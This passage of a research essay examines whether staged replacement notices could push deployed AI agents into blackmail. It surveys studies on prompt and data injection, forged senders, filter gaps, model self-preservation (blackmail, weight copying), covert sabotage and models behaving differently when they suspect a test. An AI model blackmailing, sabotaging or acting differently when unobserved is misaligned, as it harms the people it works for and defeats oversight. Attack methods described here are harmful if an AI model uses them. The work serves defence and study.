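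The evaluation's main built-in score counts only threats sent to the executive, so it fell from 78 to 26 percent. A tester relying on that score could conclude that the instructions caused most of the blackmail, when they mainly affected its form.

Other instructions from the operator can have larger effects. According to *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters*, Anthropic reduced blackmail from 96 to 37 percent by adding an instruction not to endanger people. That post and its sequel report the following blackmail rates (in percent; a dash means that they give no figure in the text):

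| Model | Told not to endanger people | Original instructions | Told that any strategy was acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 8 | 18 | 68 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15 | 28 | 61 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 91 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10 | 95 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85 | 99 | – |
| DeepSeek Chat | 74 | 72 | – |

GPT-4.1's rate with the original instructions is higher here than Anthropic's figure of 80 percent, probably in part because the experimenters used only the judging model's verdict, without the additional check for threatening words.

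The permissive instructions expressly allowed the use of people's personal information, so the rates in the last column partly measure obedience. Few operators would write such instructions, but one who tells an agent to do whatever it takes may also be encouraging it to use that information. The protective instruction worked very well on some models and hardly at all on others, so an operator would have to test it on the model in use. An outsider usually wouldn't know whether the instruction was there.

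### Hundreds of drafts, and no redrafting for other models

Lynch's team needed hundreds of prompt iterations to get blackmail from Claude, and Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that each added detail mattered.

An outside attacker would have a harder time than the researchers, who could see what the model did after each draft and then change any part of its simulated environment. An outsider writing to a working agent may never see a response and can revise only their own message. Each failed attempt also leaves a strange email that the operator's security staff might find.

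*Good Models, Bad Choices* treats the need for a skilled team as a sign that current models are fairly safe. This argument is stronger for accidents than for attacks, because a company is unlikely to arrive at the right combination of details by chance, while an adversary would be looking for it and could start from the code Anthropic released.

The adversary also wouldn't need access to the target's model, because Lynch found that prompts tuned on one Claude model worked unchanged on other developers' models. Someone who doesn't know which model a company uses could draft the message privately on a different one and send only the finished version. This would cost very little. In *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters*, running the seven models cost about $3, and having another model classify the responses cost about $15.

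The transfer was uneven, though. GPT-4o seldom blackmailed the executive, and three of the seven smaller models never did.

A more basic problem is that an adversary who rehearses in private has to guess the real company's system prompt, staff and emails, and can get only one message into that company. Lynch's team gave each model the complete scenario, with all of those details unchanged. In Nostalgebraist's variants, which changed the surroundings but not the model, the blackmail almost vanished. So there is much better evidence that a scenario transfers between models than that a message would transfer between companies.

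### The "Chekhov's gun" problem

Willison quotes Anthropic's researchers as cautioning that they had put many important pieces of information right next to each other, which could have made the possibilities unusually obvious to the model. They add that the model may also have tended to use everything it received, in line with the playwright Anton Chekhov's principle that a gun shown early in a play should go off later.

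A real mailbox holds thousands of messages, most of them irrelevant to the agent's future, so the notice would be less conspicuous and the agent might never see the compromising information. Suppose a mailbox holds 5,000 messages, one of which reveals a secret, and the agent reads 40 of them for its morning task. If those 40 are effectively a random selection, the chance that they include the secret is 40 in 5,000, or 0.8 percent. An agent could search the mailbox for leverage, but models in the text-only tests didn't have to take this extra step because the researchers had already given them the information about the affair.

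The Chekhov's gun effect, in which a model uses a detail because it seems planted for use, can't fully explain the blackmail. The affair was available in the control runs too, and no model used it for blackmail there. The smaller models also mentioned the opportunity in their reasoning far more often than they took it. Ministral 8B mentioned some form of leverage in 99 of 100 runs but blackmailed in 18. Gemma 3 12B mentioned it in 90 percent of runs with only a goal conflict and never acted on it in those runs. The experimenters counted mentions by searching for keywords, so the figures are rough, but the gap between mentions and blackmail is large.

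The blackmail tests described so far don't show whether a model would notice the same opportunity among thousands of ordinary emails, because none of them used a mailbox of realistic size. Even Nostalgebraist's variants still focused unusually tightly on the AI's replacement, as Nostalgebraist pointed out.

An adversary could try to recreate that focus by putting the notice, the deadline and an alleged secret into one message, but that message would look more suspicious. The secret would usually be false, although an agent that spread a false accusation could still embarrass its operator.

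### Permission to act, and a way to object

Lynch said nobody had seen this behavior in production because agents could read email but not send it, needed human approval to act, or ran in isolated environments. He was describing agents in mid-2025, and operators have a reason to relax these limits, since an agent that needs approval for every email saves less work. MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer, could evidently publish what it wrote.

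An operator can more easily give the agent a legitimate way to object, which the researchers deliberately left out of the scenario. In the passage Willison quotes, they say models became willing to do harm once no ethical options remained.

*Can we steer AI models toward safer actions*, a 2025 post by Wiser Human, describes an attempt to restore such an option. Wiser Human is a small research organization whose founders come from risk management and software engineering. It started from how companies handle insider risk among human staff. Even a trusted employee can come under pressure, so a well-designed workplace gives people a constructive way to respond, such as a grievance procedure or somebody to report to. The group also drew on situational crime prevention, which makes an offense less attractive by changing the circumstances around it.

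Wiser Human added measures such as escalation channels and compliance bulletins to Anthropic's blackmail scenario and tested ten models without retraining them. The best-performing measure cut blackmail across all ten from 38.7 percent of runs to 0.85 percent. If each model had the same number of runs, no model could have blackmailed in more than 8.5 percent of its runs with that measure, because a higher rate in one model would alone push the average above 0.85 percent.

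The post says that escalation channels and compliance cues both steer models toward safe actions, but it doesn't attribute the 0.85 percent to either, so that figure is not necessarily the effect of an escalation channel alone. The figure also covers only blackmail. GPT-4.1 tended to take the secret to a colleague instead of the executive, which shows that other misuse of the same information can continue when direct threats become rarer.

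An escalation channel should also help expose fake replacement notices. If an agent objects to a replacement that nobody has planned, the person who receives the objection learns that the notice was fake. This only works if somebody reads the messages and can check what the company has decided.

An adversary who expected such a channel could claim that it had closed, or that the person behind it was part of the plot. An operator could prepare for this by describing the channel in the system prompt and adding that no email can withdraw it. Wiser Human tested its measures on Anthropic's scenario, which was not designed to defeat them, so the low blackmail rate may not hold against an adversary who tries to discredit the channel.

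## How planted text reaches an agent and comes to be believed

Getting a staged notice into an agent's inbox is usually easy, but the notice works only if the agent takes it seriously. Researchers have tested agents with false approvals, payment requests and research findings, and the agents often believed them. These results are only indirect evidence about staged notices, because most of the planted texts were not about the agent's own future.

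### Commands, forged data and plain belief

An agent can obey a stranger's text as a command, mistake it for trusted data, or correctly read it as a message and believe it. Choi and colleagues provide a notation for the first two cases. They divide the data in an agent's context into trusted data, D_T, which comes from the agent's own software and tools, and untrusted data, D_U, which is anything an outsider can write. In an email, D_T includes the sender's address as the mail system recorded it, and D_U includes the subject line and the body. I stands for the agent's instructions and D_A for the attacker's text, which always arrives inside D_U. The symbol ‖ means that one text is embedded in another.

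In this fuller notation, the condition for a successful instruction injection becomes

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I ‖ D_A, (D_T, D_U)).

*Data injection* means planting false information that an agent takes for trusted data, such as a forged sender, with no command in it. It succeeds when

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T ‖ D_A, D_U)).

Here the agent carries on with the user's task but relies on facts that the attacker supplied.

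An attacker can forge a sender by writing an email body that looks as if one message ends partway through and another begins, sent by a trusted colleague. The email tool gives the model each message as labeled fields separated by punctuation. A conventional program would still treat the attacker's text as one body, but a language model has to infer where each field ends and may read the body as two messages. Even when Choi and colleagues used the wrong punctuation marks, GPT-5.2 accepted the forged data in 36 to 43 percent of attempts.

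A staged notice can work without either kind of confusion. Suppose a stranger writes that the operator is about to retire the agent, and the model reads this as exactly what it is, a statement in the body of an email from an outside address. The attacker's text stays in D_U, where it belongs. The notice has nevertheless worked if

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≠ LLM(I, (D_T, D_U))

and the difference between the two is a harmful act. Choi and colleagues give no formula for this case, but they mention a similar attack in which invented experience, hidden in a résumé, biases a model that screens job applicants.

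This is hard to defend against because an agent normally should change its behavior in response to the emails it reads. If it never did, it would be useless for handling email.

An attacker can also combine these methods. A forged sender, for instance, could make a false notice easier to believe.

### How often planted commands and forged data succeed

Choi and colleagues tested agents running on GPT-5.2 in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces with email, banking, travel booking and similar tools. They made 935 attempts to plant commands (instruction injection) and 108 to plant forged data (data injection). Against agents with various defenses, instruction injection succeeded in 0.0 to 0.7 percent of attempts and data injection in up to 50.0 percent. The 50.0 percent rate was against agents protected by a filter that screens incoming text for injected commands. The filter caught about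 a third of the injected commands and none of the forged data.

Some other defenses did better, but the only one that stopped every data injection made the agent much less useful:

| Defense | Data injections that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the model's own training | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random labels on data fields, which an attacker can't predict | 28.7% | 83.3% |
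| Rules limiting what each tool may do | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| Strict tracking of where data came from | 0% | 36.5% |

Strict tracking marks everything that came from outside and restricts any action that depends on it. In principle, this could also block a threatening email that an agent wrote because of a stranger's message, even if the agent had read the message correctly. Choi and colleagues didn't test that. Few operators would accept strict tracking, though, because it makes an agent fail at most of its ordinary work.

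The near-zero rate for commands comes from a fixed set of known attacks, so it doesn't mean that agents have stopped obeying strangers. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined planted commands with persuasion techniques such as appeals to authority, and placed them on copies of popular websites. Agents clicked the planted button or link in 25 percent of tasks on average, from 13 percent for GPT-5 to 43 percent for DeepSeek-R1. These were somewhat older models, and counting a click as a successful attack is a lenient measure. But the seller's directions that Wang and colleagues planted also steered an assistant running on GPT-5.

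Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, show that planted emails can succeed far more often when the attacker revises them. They tested an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose user had asked it only to summarize messages. The attacker, another model, had to write an email that would make the assistant send one. Unrevised emails succeeded in under 1 percent of cases. When the attacker could see the assistant's response and try again, up to 15 times in each of three separate attempts, it succeeded in 96.7 percent.

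The most common successful trick was to quote an invented earlier message from the user. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had recognized the unrevised email as an injection, but it treated the forged quotation as something its user had written. This falls between data injection and plain belief, because the attacker didn't imitate any field of the email system but the model still attributed the text to the wrong person.

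An outsider attacking a real company would normally get no such feedback. That may matter less than it seems, because the attacker's first email succeeded in 61.4 percent of cases. But the attacker also had the assistant's system prompt, which an outsider usually lacks. The best emails also worked unchanged on three other models in 63 to 93 percent of cases.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also told the attacker to rely on argument alone, without inventing quotations or agreements. Under this rule it rarely succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its success rate against GPT-5.2 was 79 percent, partly because it broke the rule. For at least one strong model, then, the apparent source of a message seems to have mattered more than its persuasiveness.

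### Why defenses against commands can miss a false statement

A defense that separates commands from data prevents outside text from acting as an instruction. A staged notice contains no instruction, so it can get past even a defense that works perfectly.

Defenses that look for instructions can miss a planted notice that only makes a false claim. *INFUSE* (2026), a collection of injection tests, includes a defense in which a second model rewrites incoming text. The second model is told to remove anything that resembles a command and to preserve numbers and structured data exactly. An announcement that a new system will take over at midnight contains no command, so the model has nothing to remove. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) identifies the same gap in DataSentinel, a detector that gives a model a test instruction and raises an alarm if the incoming text makes the model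 abandon it. A false claim that contains no instruction does not trigger the alarm.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that no mechanism within the current design of language models can guarantee that they keep instructions separate from data. Such a guarantee would solve only part of the problem, because an agent that never mistook data for instructions could still believe false information in the data.

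Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an emailed request for a travel refund that says the department head has approved it. Whether the agent should pay depends on whether the department head really did. To test existing filters, they wrote 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in one clause. In one version, the clause claimed that the assistant already had authority to reply. Two of Meta's injection filters scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

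When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3 70B replied to 54 percent of the emails that claimed authority. A version of the model trained to resist injected commands replied to 88 percent. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suspect that this training taught the model to recognize the usual wording of attacks rather than to consider what its user had authorized.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the closest comparison between a command and a statement in *ClawSafety*. They showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 three fake compliance alerts with the same visual style. Two contained an instruction to update a record. In both cases the agent compared the alert with other sources and refused, although in one it repeated the false value in its warning. The third alert contained only a statement that two records didn't match. The agent checked nothing and included the false value in a report addressed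 to a vice president.

This demonstration is instructive but weak evidence of a general rule, because it involves one model and three alerts that also differed in content. An experiment by Thornton, cited in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, found contrary evidence. Planted comments claiming that a piece of code had already passed an audit didn't significantly change the verdicts of eight code-reviewing models. But a code reviewer can check the code itself, while an agent that reads about its own retirement may have nothing to check the claim against.

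### What agents tend to believe

Zhan and colleagues ran five agents more than 11,000 times to see how far they trusted what their tools returned. In the most relevant part, an agent had to decide whether a claim was true after retrieving ten passages of text. With no planted passages, the agents gave a wrong verdict 7.9 percent of the time. The rate rose to 40.2 percent with one planted passage, 55.8 percent with three, and 57.9 percent with five. A single false passage accounted for most of the increase, which matters because a staged notice would usually be one message among many.

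Planted passages in the neutral style of a news agency misled the agents 54.8 percent of the time, compared with 42.4 percent for a formal style full of citations and 36.9 percent for rumor. Zhan and colleagues suggest that training has made models more resistant to openly persuasive text, but not to text that sounds like plain fact. An ordinary administrative notice is closer to the news-agency style.

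Agents also judged confident and cautious versions of the same claims. They wrongly rejected 14.5 percent of true claims in cautious wording and 6.8 percent in confident wording. Wording made little difference for false claims, which agents got wrong 45.7 percent of the time when the claims sounded confident and 43.1 percent when they sounded cautious. So an adversary would gain no clear advantage from sounding certain, while an operator who announced a real change in tentative terms might be less likely to be believed. Neither conclusion is firm, because the extra rejections of true claims came from only two of the five models, and the published percentages suggest about fifteen claims per model in each condition.

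Five models released after the main experiments did better, but they still gave wrong verdicts 42.5 percent of the time on average when half the passages were false. Their error rates ranged from 26.3 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 52.4 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2.

Neither Zhan and colleagues nor Choi and colleagues tested replacement notices. A model can check a claim about the world against its general knowledge and other passages, but that knowledge doesn't cover its operator's plans. This could make it more likely to believe a notice or more cautious about it. Claude Opus 4's reasoning in the June 2025 study is a small hint that both could happen. It included doubt about the assurance that the model's successor would share its priorities, but apparently none about the news that there would be a successor.

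Whether an agent acts on a message also depends on who appears to have sent it. In one of Wei and colleagues' tests, malicious emails appeared to come from coworkers named in the agent's files, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked all 40 of the planted secrets. When the researchers replaced the names with job titles, it leaked 19. The sender's rank mattered less than whether the request suited the sender's job. An email in the treasurer's name got the agent to leak data, but one in the name of the higher-ranking chief financial officer did not. If this also holds for staged notices, operators can't rely on protecting only their executives' identities, because a notice in the name of whoever normally maintains the software may be more convincing.

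Supporting evidence can also make a false claim more believable. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that seven models mostly resisted plain misinformation. But when several other models had worked together to refine the false evidence, the tested models' belief in the false claims rose by 93 percent on average. An attacker with one email has limited room for such evidence.

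An agent may not have to believe a notice to act on it. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, wrote 196 false notices about payments, passwords and practical arrangements. Five models rated how credible each notice was, and then a user asked them to do what the notice required. Depending on the model, they complied with 27 to 99 percent of the notices they had just rated untrustworthy.

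Those models had a user's request to follow, but a model reading a staged notice would not. In a variation closer to a staged notice, the user forwarded the notice and asked the model only to handle it appropriately. Compliance with distrusted notices then fell from 67 to 27 percent. The remaining compliance is consistent with Claude Opus 4 copying its weights in response to the evidence about Wagner that Anthropic itself considered barely plausible. A notice that looks somewhat suspicious could therefore still affect what an agent does.

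### Checking a retirement notice

Suppose an agent that sorts a company's mail finds an email in the IT manager's name. According to the email, the company will replace the agent with a newer system tonight. The company has no such plan. The agent could check the sender's address, look for a digital signature, contact the manager some other way, or consult the deployment record, which lists the systems the company runs and when it will replace them.

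| Check | A stranger using the manager's name | A thief using the manager's real account | The real manager, who is mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's full address | Catches most cases | Misses | Misses |
| Digital signature | Catches | Misses if the thief can sign as the manager | Misses |
| Asking the manager through another channel | Catches | Catches, unless the thief controls that channel too | May miss |
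| Deployment record | Catches | Catches, unless the account can edit the record | Catches |

The sender check works only if the agent looks at something a stranger can't choose. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent on the chat service Discord whose attacker changed his display name to match the owner's. In their existing channel, the agent noticed that the account's ID was wrong. When the attacker opened a new private channel, the agent accepted him as the owner and went along with his orders to shut down the system, delete files and transfer administrator access. The attacker gave orders rather than planting a notice, but the case shows that an agent can check the ID in one conversation and fail to check it in the next.

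A digital signature is stronger, because a stranger can't produce one without the manager's secret key. It proves who signed the message and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the message is true. The signed text also has to include a date and identify the agent it refers to, or an adversary could reuse an old notice about a different system.

Identity checks aren't enough when an account has been stolen, because the address is genuine and many mail programs will add a signature for anyone who has logged in. The agent has to confirm the retirement outside the account, either by reaching the manager by phone or chat or by checking the deployment record. It should take the contact details from its system prompt, since any number in the email could be the thief's. Checking the deployment record also fails if the thief can edit it, but somebody with that much access could probably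 shut the agent down or change its instructions directly, and would have less reason to provoke it.

An attacker can fake the results of a check. In another of Choi and colleagues' attacks, an outsider submitted malicious code to a software project with a description that imitated the record of an agent fetching the code and receiving a harmless change. Three widely used coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, treated the code as already fetched. They reviewed the harmless imitation and approved the malicious code without looking at it. They asked a human to confirm, but their explanation rested on the same mistake. An email could similarly include a fake result from a check of the deployment record. It would be safer for conventional software outside the model to run the check and withhold or label the email before the model reads it.

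A change of mission is harder to check than a retirement. A retirement has a date and an entry in a record, but a company's change of direction may exist only in meetings and messages. The operator can avoid this problem by treating the system prompt as the only record of the agent's mission, so the mission stays the same until somebody edits the prompt.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that some claims will remain impossible to check, and that no policy can handle those perfectly. If an agent can't distinguish a true message that it should act on from an attacker's false message that it shouldn't, it must act with the same probability p in both cases. It makes a mistake with probability 1 − p when the message is true and p when it is false. These error rates add up to 1, so the agent can reduce one only by increasing the other.

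The argument applies to some responses to a retirement notice. An agent about to be retired should perhaps avoid starting long tasks and prepare a handover, and if it can't tell whether the notice is real, it will sometimes do this needlessly or fail to do it when it should. But the argument doesn't apply to blackmail, which is wrong whether or not the notice is true, so an agent can rule it out altogether without losing any legitimate action. Detecting planted notices still matters because current models may not reliably refrain from blackmail.

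### Announcing changes through one authenticated channel

The checks suggest a policy in which the operator announces any replacement or change of mission through a single authenticated channel, and tells the agent in its system prompt to disregard such news from anywhere else.

An agent can ignore emailed replacement notices with less harm to its work than most other claims in its mail. An agent that handles refunds, for example, couldn't do its job if it ignored every approval sent by email. But it rarely needs to learn about its own retirement from an email, because the operator makes that decision and can announce it through another channel.

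Some evidence suggests that agents follow rules of this sort. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents emails in which a colleague asked them to do a task their user had authorized and to send an outsider a message the user had not authorized. When the user set no explicit limit, GPT-5.2 sent the message in 65 percent of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 percent. When the user said that outside communication needed approval, the rates fell to 12 percent for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. But nobody in these scenarios tried to talk the agent out of the rule.

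Warnings about false messages have had less consistent results. Kanaan and colleagues found that a simple forewarning significantly reduced harmful actions in four of five models. Gemini 3.6 Flash's rate fell from 29 to 7 percent, but the model also became less willing to act on genuine notices, completing 48 percent of those tasks instead of 89 percent. Qwen3-14B's rate fell only from 99 to 97 percent. A warning that covers only replacement and changes of mission should interfere less with genuine tasks, since it gives the agent no reason to distrust an invoice. Researchers would still have to test whether it works, because a notice remains in the context after the agent decides to disregard it.

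Having the agent assess a message before acting on it may also help. In the same study, harmful actions were 15 percentage points more common when the researchers left out the question about credibility. An operator could therefore have the agent record whether a notice came through the approved channel before it continues.

The policy is weaker against hints. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4, the model learned about its replacement from ordinary emails rather than a formal announcement. An adversary could mention a supposed migration in passing, and the agent might not recognize it as news it should disregard. If the operator blocked every message that mentioned new software, the agent would miss a lot of real work.

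*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) warns that once an agent has stored a malicious rule in long-term memory, the rule can later return to its context as trusted guidance, even if it came from an untrusted source. The same could happen to a false notice. On Monday, an agent might correctly distrust an email saying it will be retired, but still write a note about the retirement, and on Thursday read that note as fact. To prevent this, the agent's software could store each note's source with it and judge the note by that source when the agent reads it again.

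An agent that follows the policy will ignore an emailed order to stop, even from an engineer who has discovered a serious fault. The operator therefore needs an emergency shutdown that doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

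## Whether agents act differently when they believe the situation is real

When an agent reads a staged notice at work, the company, the colleagues and the files are real, and only the notice is fake. In the 2025 experiments everything was fake, and models can often tell. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) credits Needham and colleagues with showing in 2025 that leading models can distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use. Test results will make a model look safer than it is at work if it behaves well because it recognizes the test, and more dangerous if it misbehaves because it takes the scenario for fiction.

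### Claude Opus 4's own verdict

In one version of the blackmail scenario, Lynch's team instructed Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test or a real deployment. Willison quotes the study's finding that the model blackmailed far more often when it wrote in its reasoning that the deployment was real. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Lynch puts the rate at 55 percent of the runs where the model concluded that the situation was real and 6.5 percent of those where it concluded that it was in an evaluation.

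The researchers didn't control which belief the model reached in each run, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that believing the situation was real made the model more willing to blackmail.

Runs in which the model calls the scenario a test could contain less blackmail even if that belief has no effect on what it does. The model may reason more carefully in some runs than in others, and careful reasoning could lead it both to suspect a test, because the emails fit together so neatly, and to conclude separately that blackmail is wrong. In that case, an adversary would gain nothing by making a replacement notice more realistic. A model that had already decided to refuse might also call the scenario a test as a further reason to refuse.

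The model's stated belief may not have guided its actions. The instruction raised the question of whether the situation was real, so the model had to write something, even if its answer didn't influence what it did next.

If the split were causal, we could use it to predict an agent's overall rate. Let q be the share of runs in which the agent judges the situation real. Then

blackmail rate = 0.55q + 0.065(1 − q).

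An agent that believed the situation was real half the time would blackmail in about 31 percent of runs. If it believed a test was real only a tenth of the time, the test would measure a blackmail rate of about 11 percent. If the same agent always believed its deployment was real, it would blackmail in 55 percent of runs, nearly five times the rate measured in the test.

However, no value of q gives a blackmail rate above 55 percent, whereas Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 96 percent of runs in the study's main comparison. Unless the scenarios differed in some other way, asking the model whether it was in a test must have reduced blackmail even in the runs where it answered no. Perhaps the question made it think about how its behavior would look to someone else. Operators don't normally ask their agents this question, so the 55 percent figure doesn't predict how often a deployed agent would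 blackmail.

### Suppressing a model's recognition of tests

To test whether the belief matters, researchers have to change it while keeping the scenario the same, most simply by telling the model whether it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to produce a marker when it suspects a test. Saying in the system prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker almost to zero. Saying that the model was deployed had a much weaker effect, possibly because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. These results don't show whether harmful behavior changed along with suspicion.

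Researchers can also intervene inside the model, using activation steering. A model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations. Some directions in the space of possible activations correspond roughly to concepts, so researchers can weaken a concept by pushing the activations away from its direction.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports the most detailed experiment of this kind. For one of the directions, the researchers took a sentence describing an AI undergoing testing through a simulated conversation, and another describing an AI having a conversation. They recorded the model's activations at the end of each and subtracted:

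v = a(testing) − a(conversation).

Then, in simplified form, they replaced the activations h at every token with

h′ = h − αv,

where α sets the strength of the push. If α is too small, nothing changes, and if it is too large, the model produces nonsense. The researchers chose the strengths by trial and error and discarded garbled responses.

They tested fourteen directions. Four came from pairs of sentences like the one above, and the other ten came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features that people can often interpret. The researchers had labeled these features with phrases such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream".

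The main test used 100 honeypot scenarios, which offer a model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. One example from the honeypot dataset closely resembles a staged replacement notice. According to the emails, a system called ARIA will replace the model unless quarterly revenue reaches $12 million. The model can falsify the records. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the scenario was designed to test whether it would manipulate the records.

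The researchers repeated the experiment on two other sets of tests, one about sabotaging research and one about financial crime. The last column of the table gives the rate for an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, without steering (a dash means the card's text gives no figure).

| Test | Runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion | Harmful actions, normally | Highest rate with recognition suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4 |
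|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0 of 100 | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0 of 50 | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0 | 0 | – |

Suppressing any of the fourteen directions made the model voice suspicion less often in the honeypots, but only some of these suppressions led to harmful actions. For most, the rate of harmful actions was between zero and 5 percent.

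Any strong interference might make a model behave worse, so the researchers also steered along ten randomly chosen features at the same strength. The model took no harmful actions under this steering, which is good evidence that the content of the suppressed features mattered.

Which aspect of the content mattered is less certain. A direction intended to represent testing could also partly represent ethical behavior, and suppressing it would then weaken both. Anthropic considers this unlikely because the sentence pairs don't mention good or bad conduct, but can't rule it out.

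In one scenario, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files and said nothing about a test. When steering suppressed the testing direction, the model deleted the files without discussing whether it should. It may have refused originally in part because it recognized the test without saying so. Alternatively, as Anthropic acknowledges, the steering may just have damaged the model's reasoning.

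The 8–9 percent rate is the highest of fourteen results, so chance has probably inflated it somewhat. But steering may remove only part of a model's recognition that it is being tested, which would make the measured effect too small. Even after correcting for either error, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would probably still blackmail less readily than Claude Opus 4 did. In this experiment, removing recognition raised the rate of harm from roughly zero to a low rate, which matters mainly if an adversary can make many attempts.

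An earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, from partway through training, was more sensitive to steering than the final version, and under some kinds of steering it misbehaved more often than Claude Sonnet 4. The final version's smaller response suggests that later training improved its behavior in ways that didn't depend on recognizing tests.

Anthropic also looked for this relationship without steering. The researchers ran the earlier version ten times on each of the 100 honeypots and measured how active four of the suspicious features were. In runs where the model didn't mention a test, these measurements were slightly better than chance at predicting whether it would misbehave. So recognizing a test without saying so seems to have some effect on the model's behavior without steering, but it explains only a small part of the variation between runs.

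The final experiment used 50 longer audits, in which another model played the people and tools around Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing some of the directions again increased harmful behavior, but mostly the model went along with harmful directives and followed the scenario's lead. It didn't start pursuing harmful goals of its own. A staged notice contains no directive, so the increase in obedience has little bearing on it. The greater tendency to follow a scenario's lead is more worrying, because a staged notice is an attempt to lead an agent.

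### Other interventions and the models of 2026

In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI investigated something similar while studying how to train models not to scheme. According to *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), their models often mentioned the evaluation in their reasoning, and interventions that removed this awareness reliably increased misbehavior. The increase was consistent but may have been small. Still, the result agrees in direction with Anthropic's and comes from another developer.

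Apollo also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and, according to Fortune (2025), couldn't rule out that the model's low deception rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness."

Hua and colleagues used steering to make a model act as if it were deployed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that their method weakened test-related behavior and shifted the model's outputs toward those typical of deployment. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) applied their steering direction to Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The experimenters took the 55 prompts that had aroused the most suspicion in a safety benchmark and ran each one 500 times at every steering setting, for a total of 27,500 runs per setting. They then separated runs in which the model thought it was being tested for ability from those in which it thought it was being tested for safety.

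Agents that suspected they were being tested for ability were more likely to comply with the request. This makes sense, because refusing passes a safety test but would normally fail an ability test. Knowing that an agent suspects a test, without knowing which kind, is therefore not enough to predict whether it will behave better.

Anthropic had trouble interpreting its blackmail tests once its models began to recognize them. Willison quotes the Claude Haiku 4.5 system card, in which the company declined to publish full results for its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios. The model had clearly voiced suspicion in all three, so Anthropic didn't trust that its behavior there showed what it would do in a real emergency. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give any verdict on another model's alignment for the same reason.

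Anthropic again suppressed the model's internal recognition that it was being tested when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that some kinds of misbehavior increased modestly, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and that effects on other tests were limited. AISTR's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, a blog post and so a weaker source, describes a similar pattern in Claude Mythos Preview.

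Anthropic suggests that suspicion of being tested may be part of how Claude Opus 4.6 recognizes attempts at misuse. If so, a suspicious request in real use would trigger the same suspicion, and suppressing it in an experiment would exaggerate the danger. Mowshowitz thought this should be fairly easy to test. He also notes that the steering reduced the model's stated suspicion much more than its unstated awareness, which would make the experiment understate the danger.

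Newer models still recognize tests. Anthropic describes evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 as significant and not always verbalized. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports noticeable verbalized awareness in about 6 percent of audit transcripts, generally in the most extreme scenarios. It also reports that this is a sharp rise from earlier models. Anthropic says the awareness has had only modest effects on behavior so far.

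Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an attempt to read a model's unspoken beliefs from its activations. One tool translated the activations into ordinary language, and a Claude-based investigator compared the translations with what the model had written. In some transcripts, the model apparently thought it was being tested, never said so, and behaved well. In others, it apparently thought that the environment was fake and that someone had given it a chance to take an unauthorized action, and it took the action anyway.

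Most of these transcripts came from an early version of the model, and the company had already flagged them as concerning, so they don't show how common either pattern is. But they do show that a model can recognize a test and still behave badly.

### A model that sabotaged tests it suspected

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated research job in which models could secretly undermine an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro said in 12 of its 20 runs that the scenario might be an evaluation. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight.

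The model committed sabotage in 58 percent of the runs where it suspected a test and in 50 percent of the eight runs where it did not. The difference is far too small to mean anything by itself, because one more case of sabotage in the second group would have raised its rate to 63 percent and reversed the order.

There are still enough runs to show that Gemini 3.1 Pro did not follow Claude Opus 4's pattern of behaving much better in runs it called tests, at least in this scenario. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had sabotaged suspected tests only 6.5 percent of the time, the chance of it doing so in seven or more of 12 runs would have been about three in a million.

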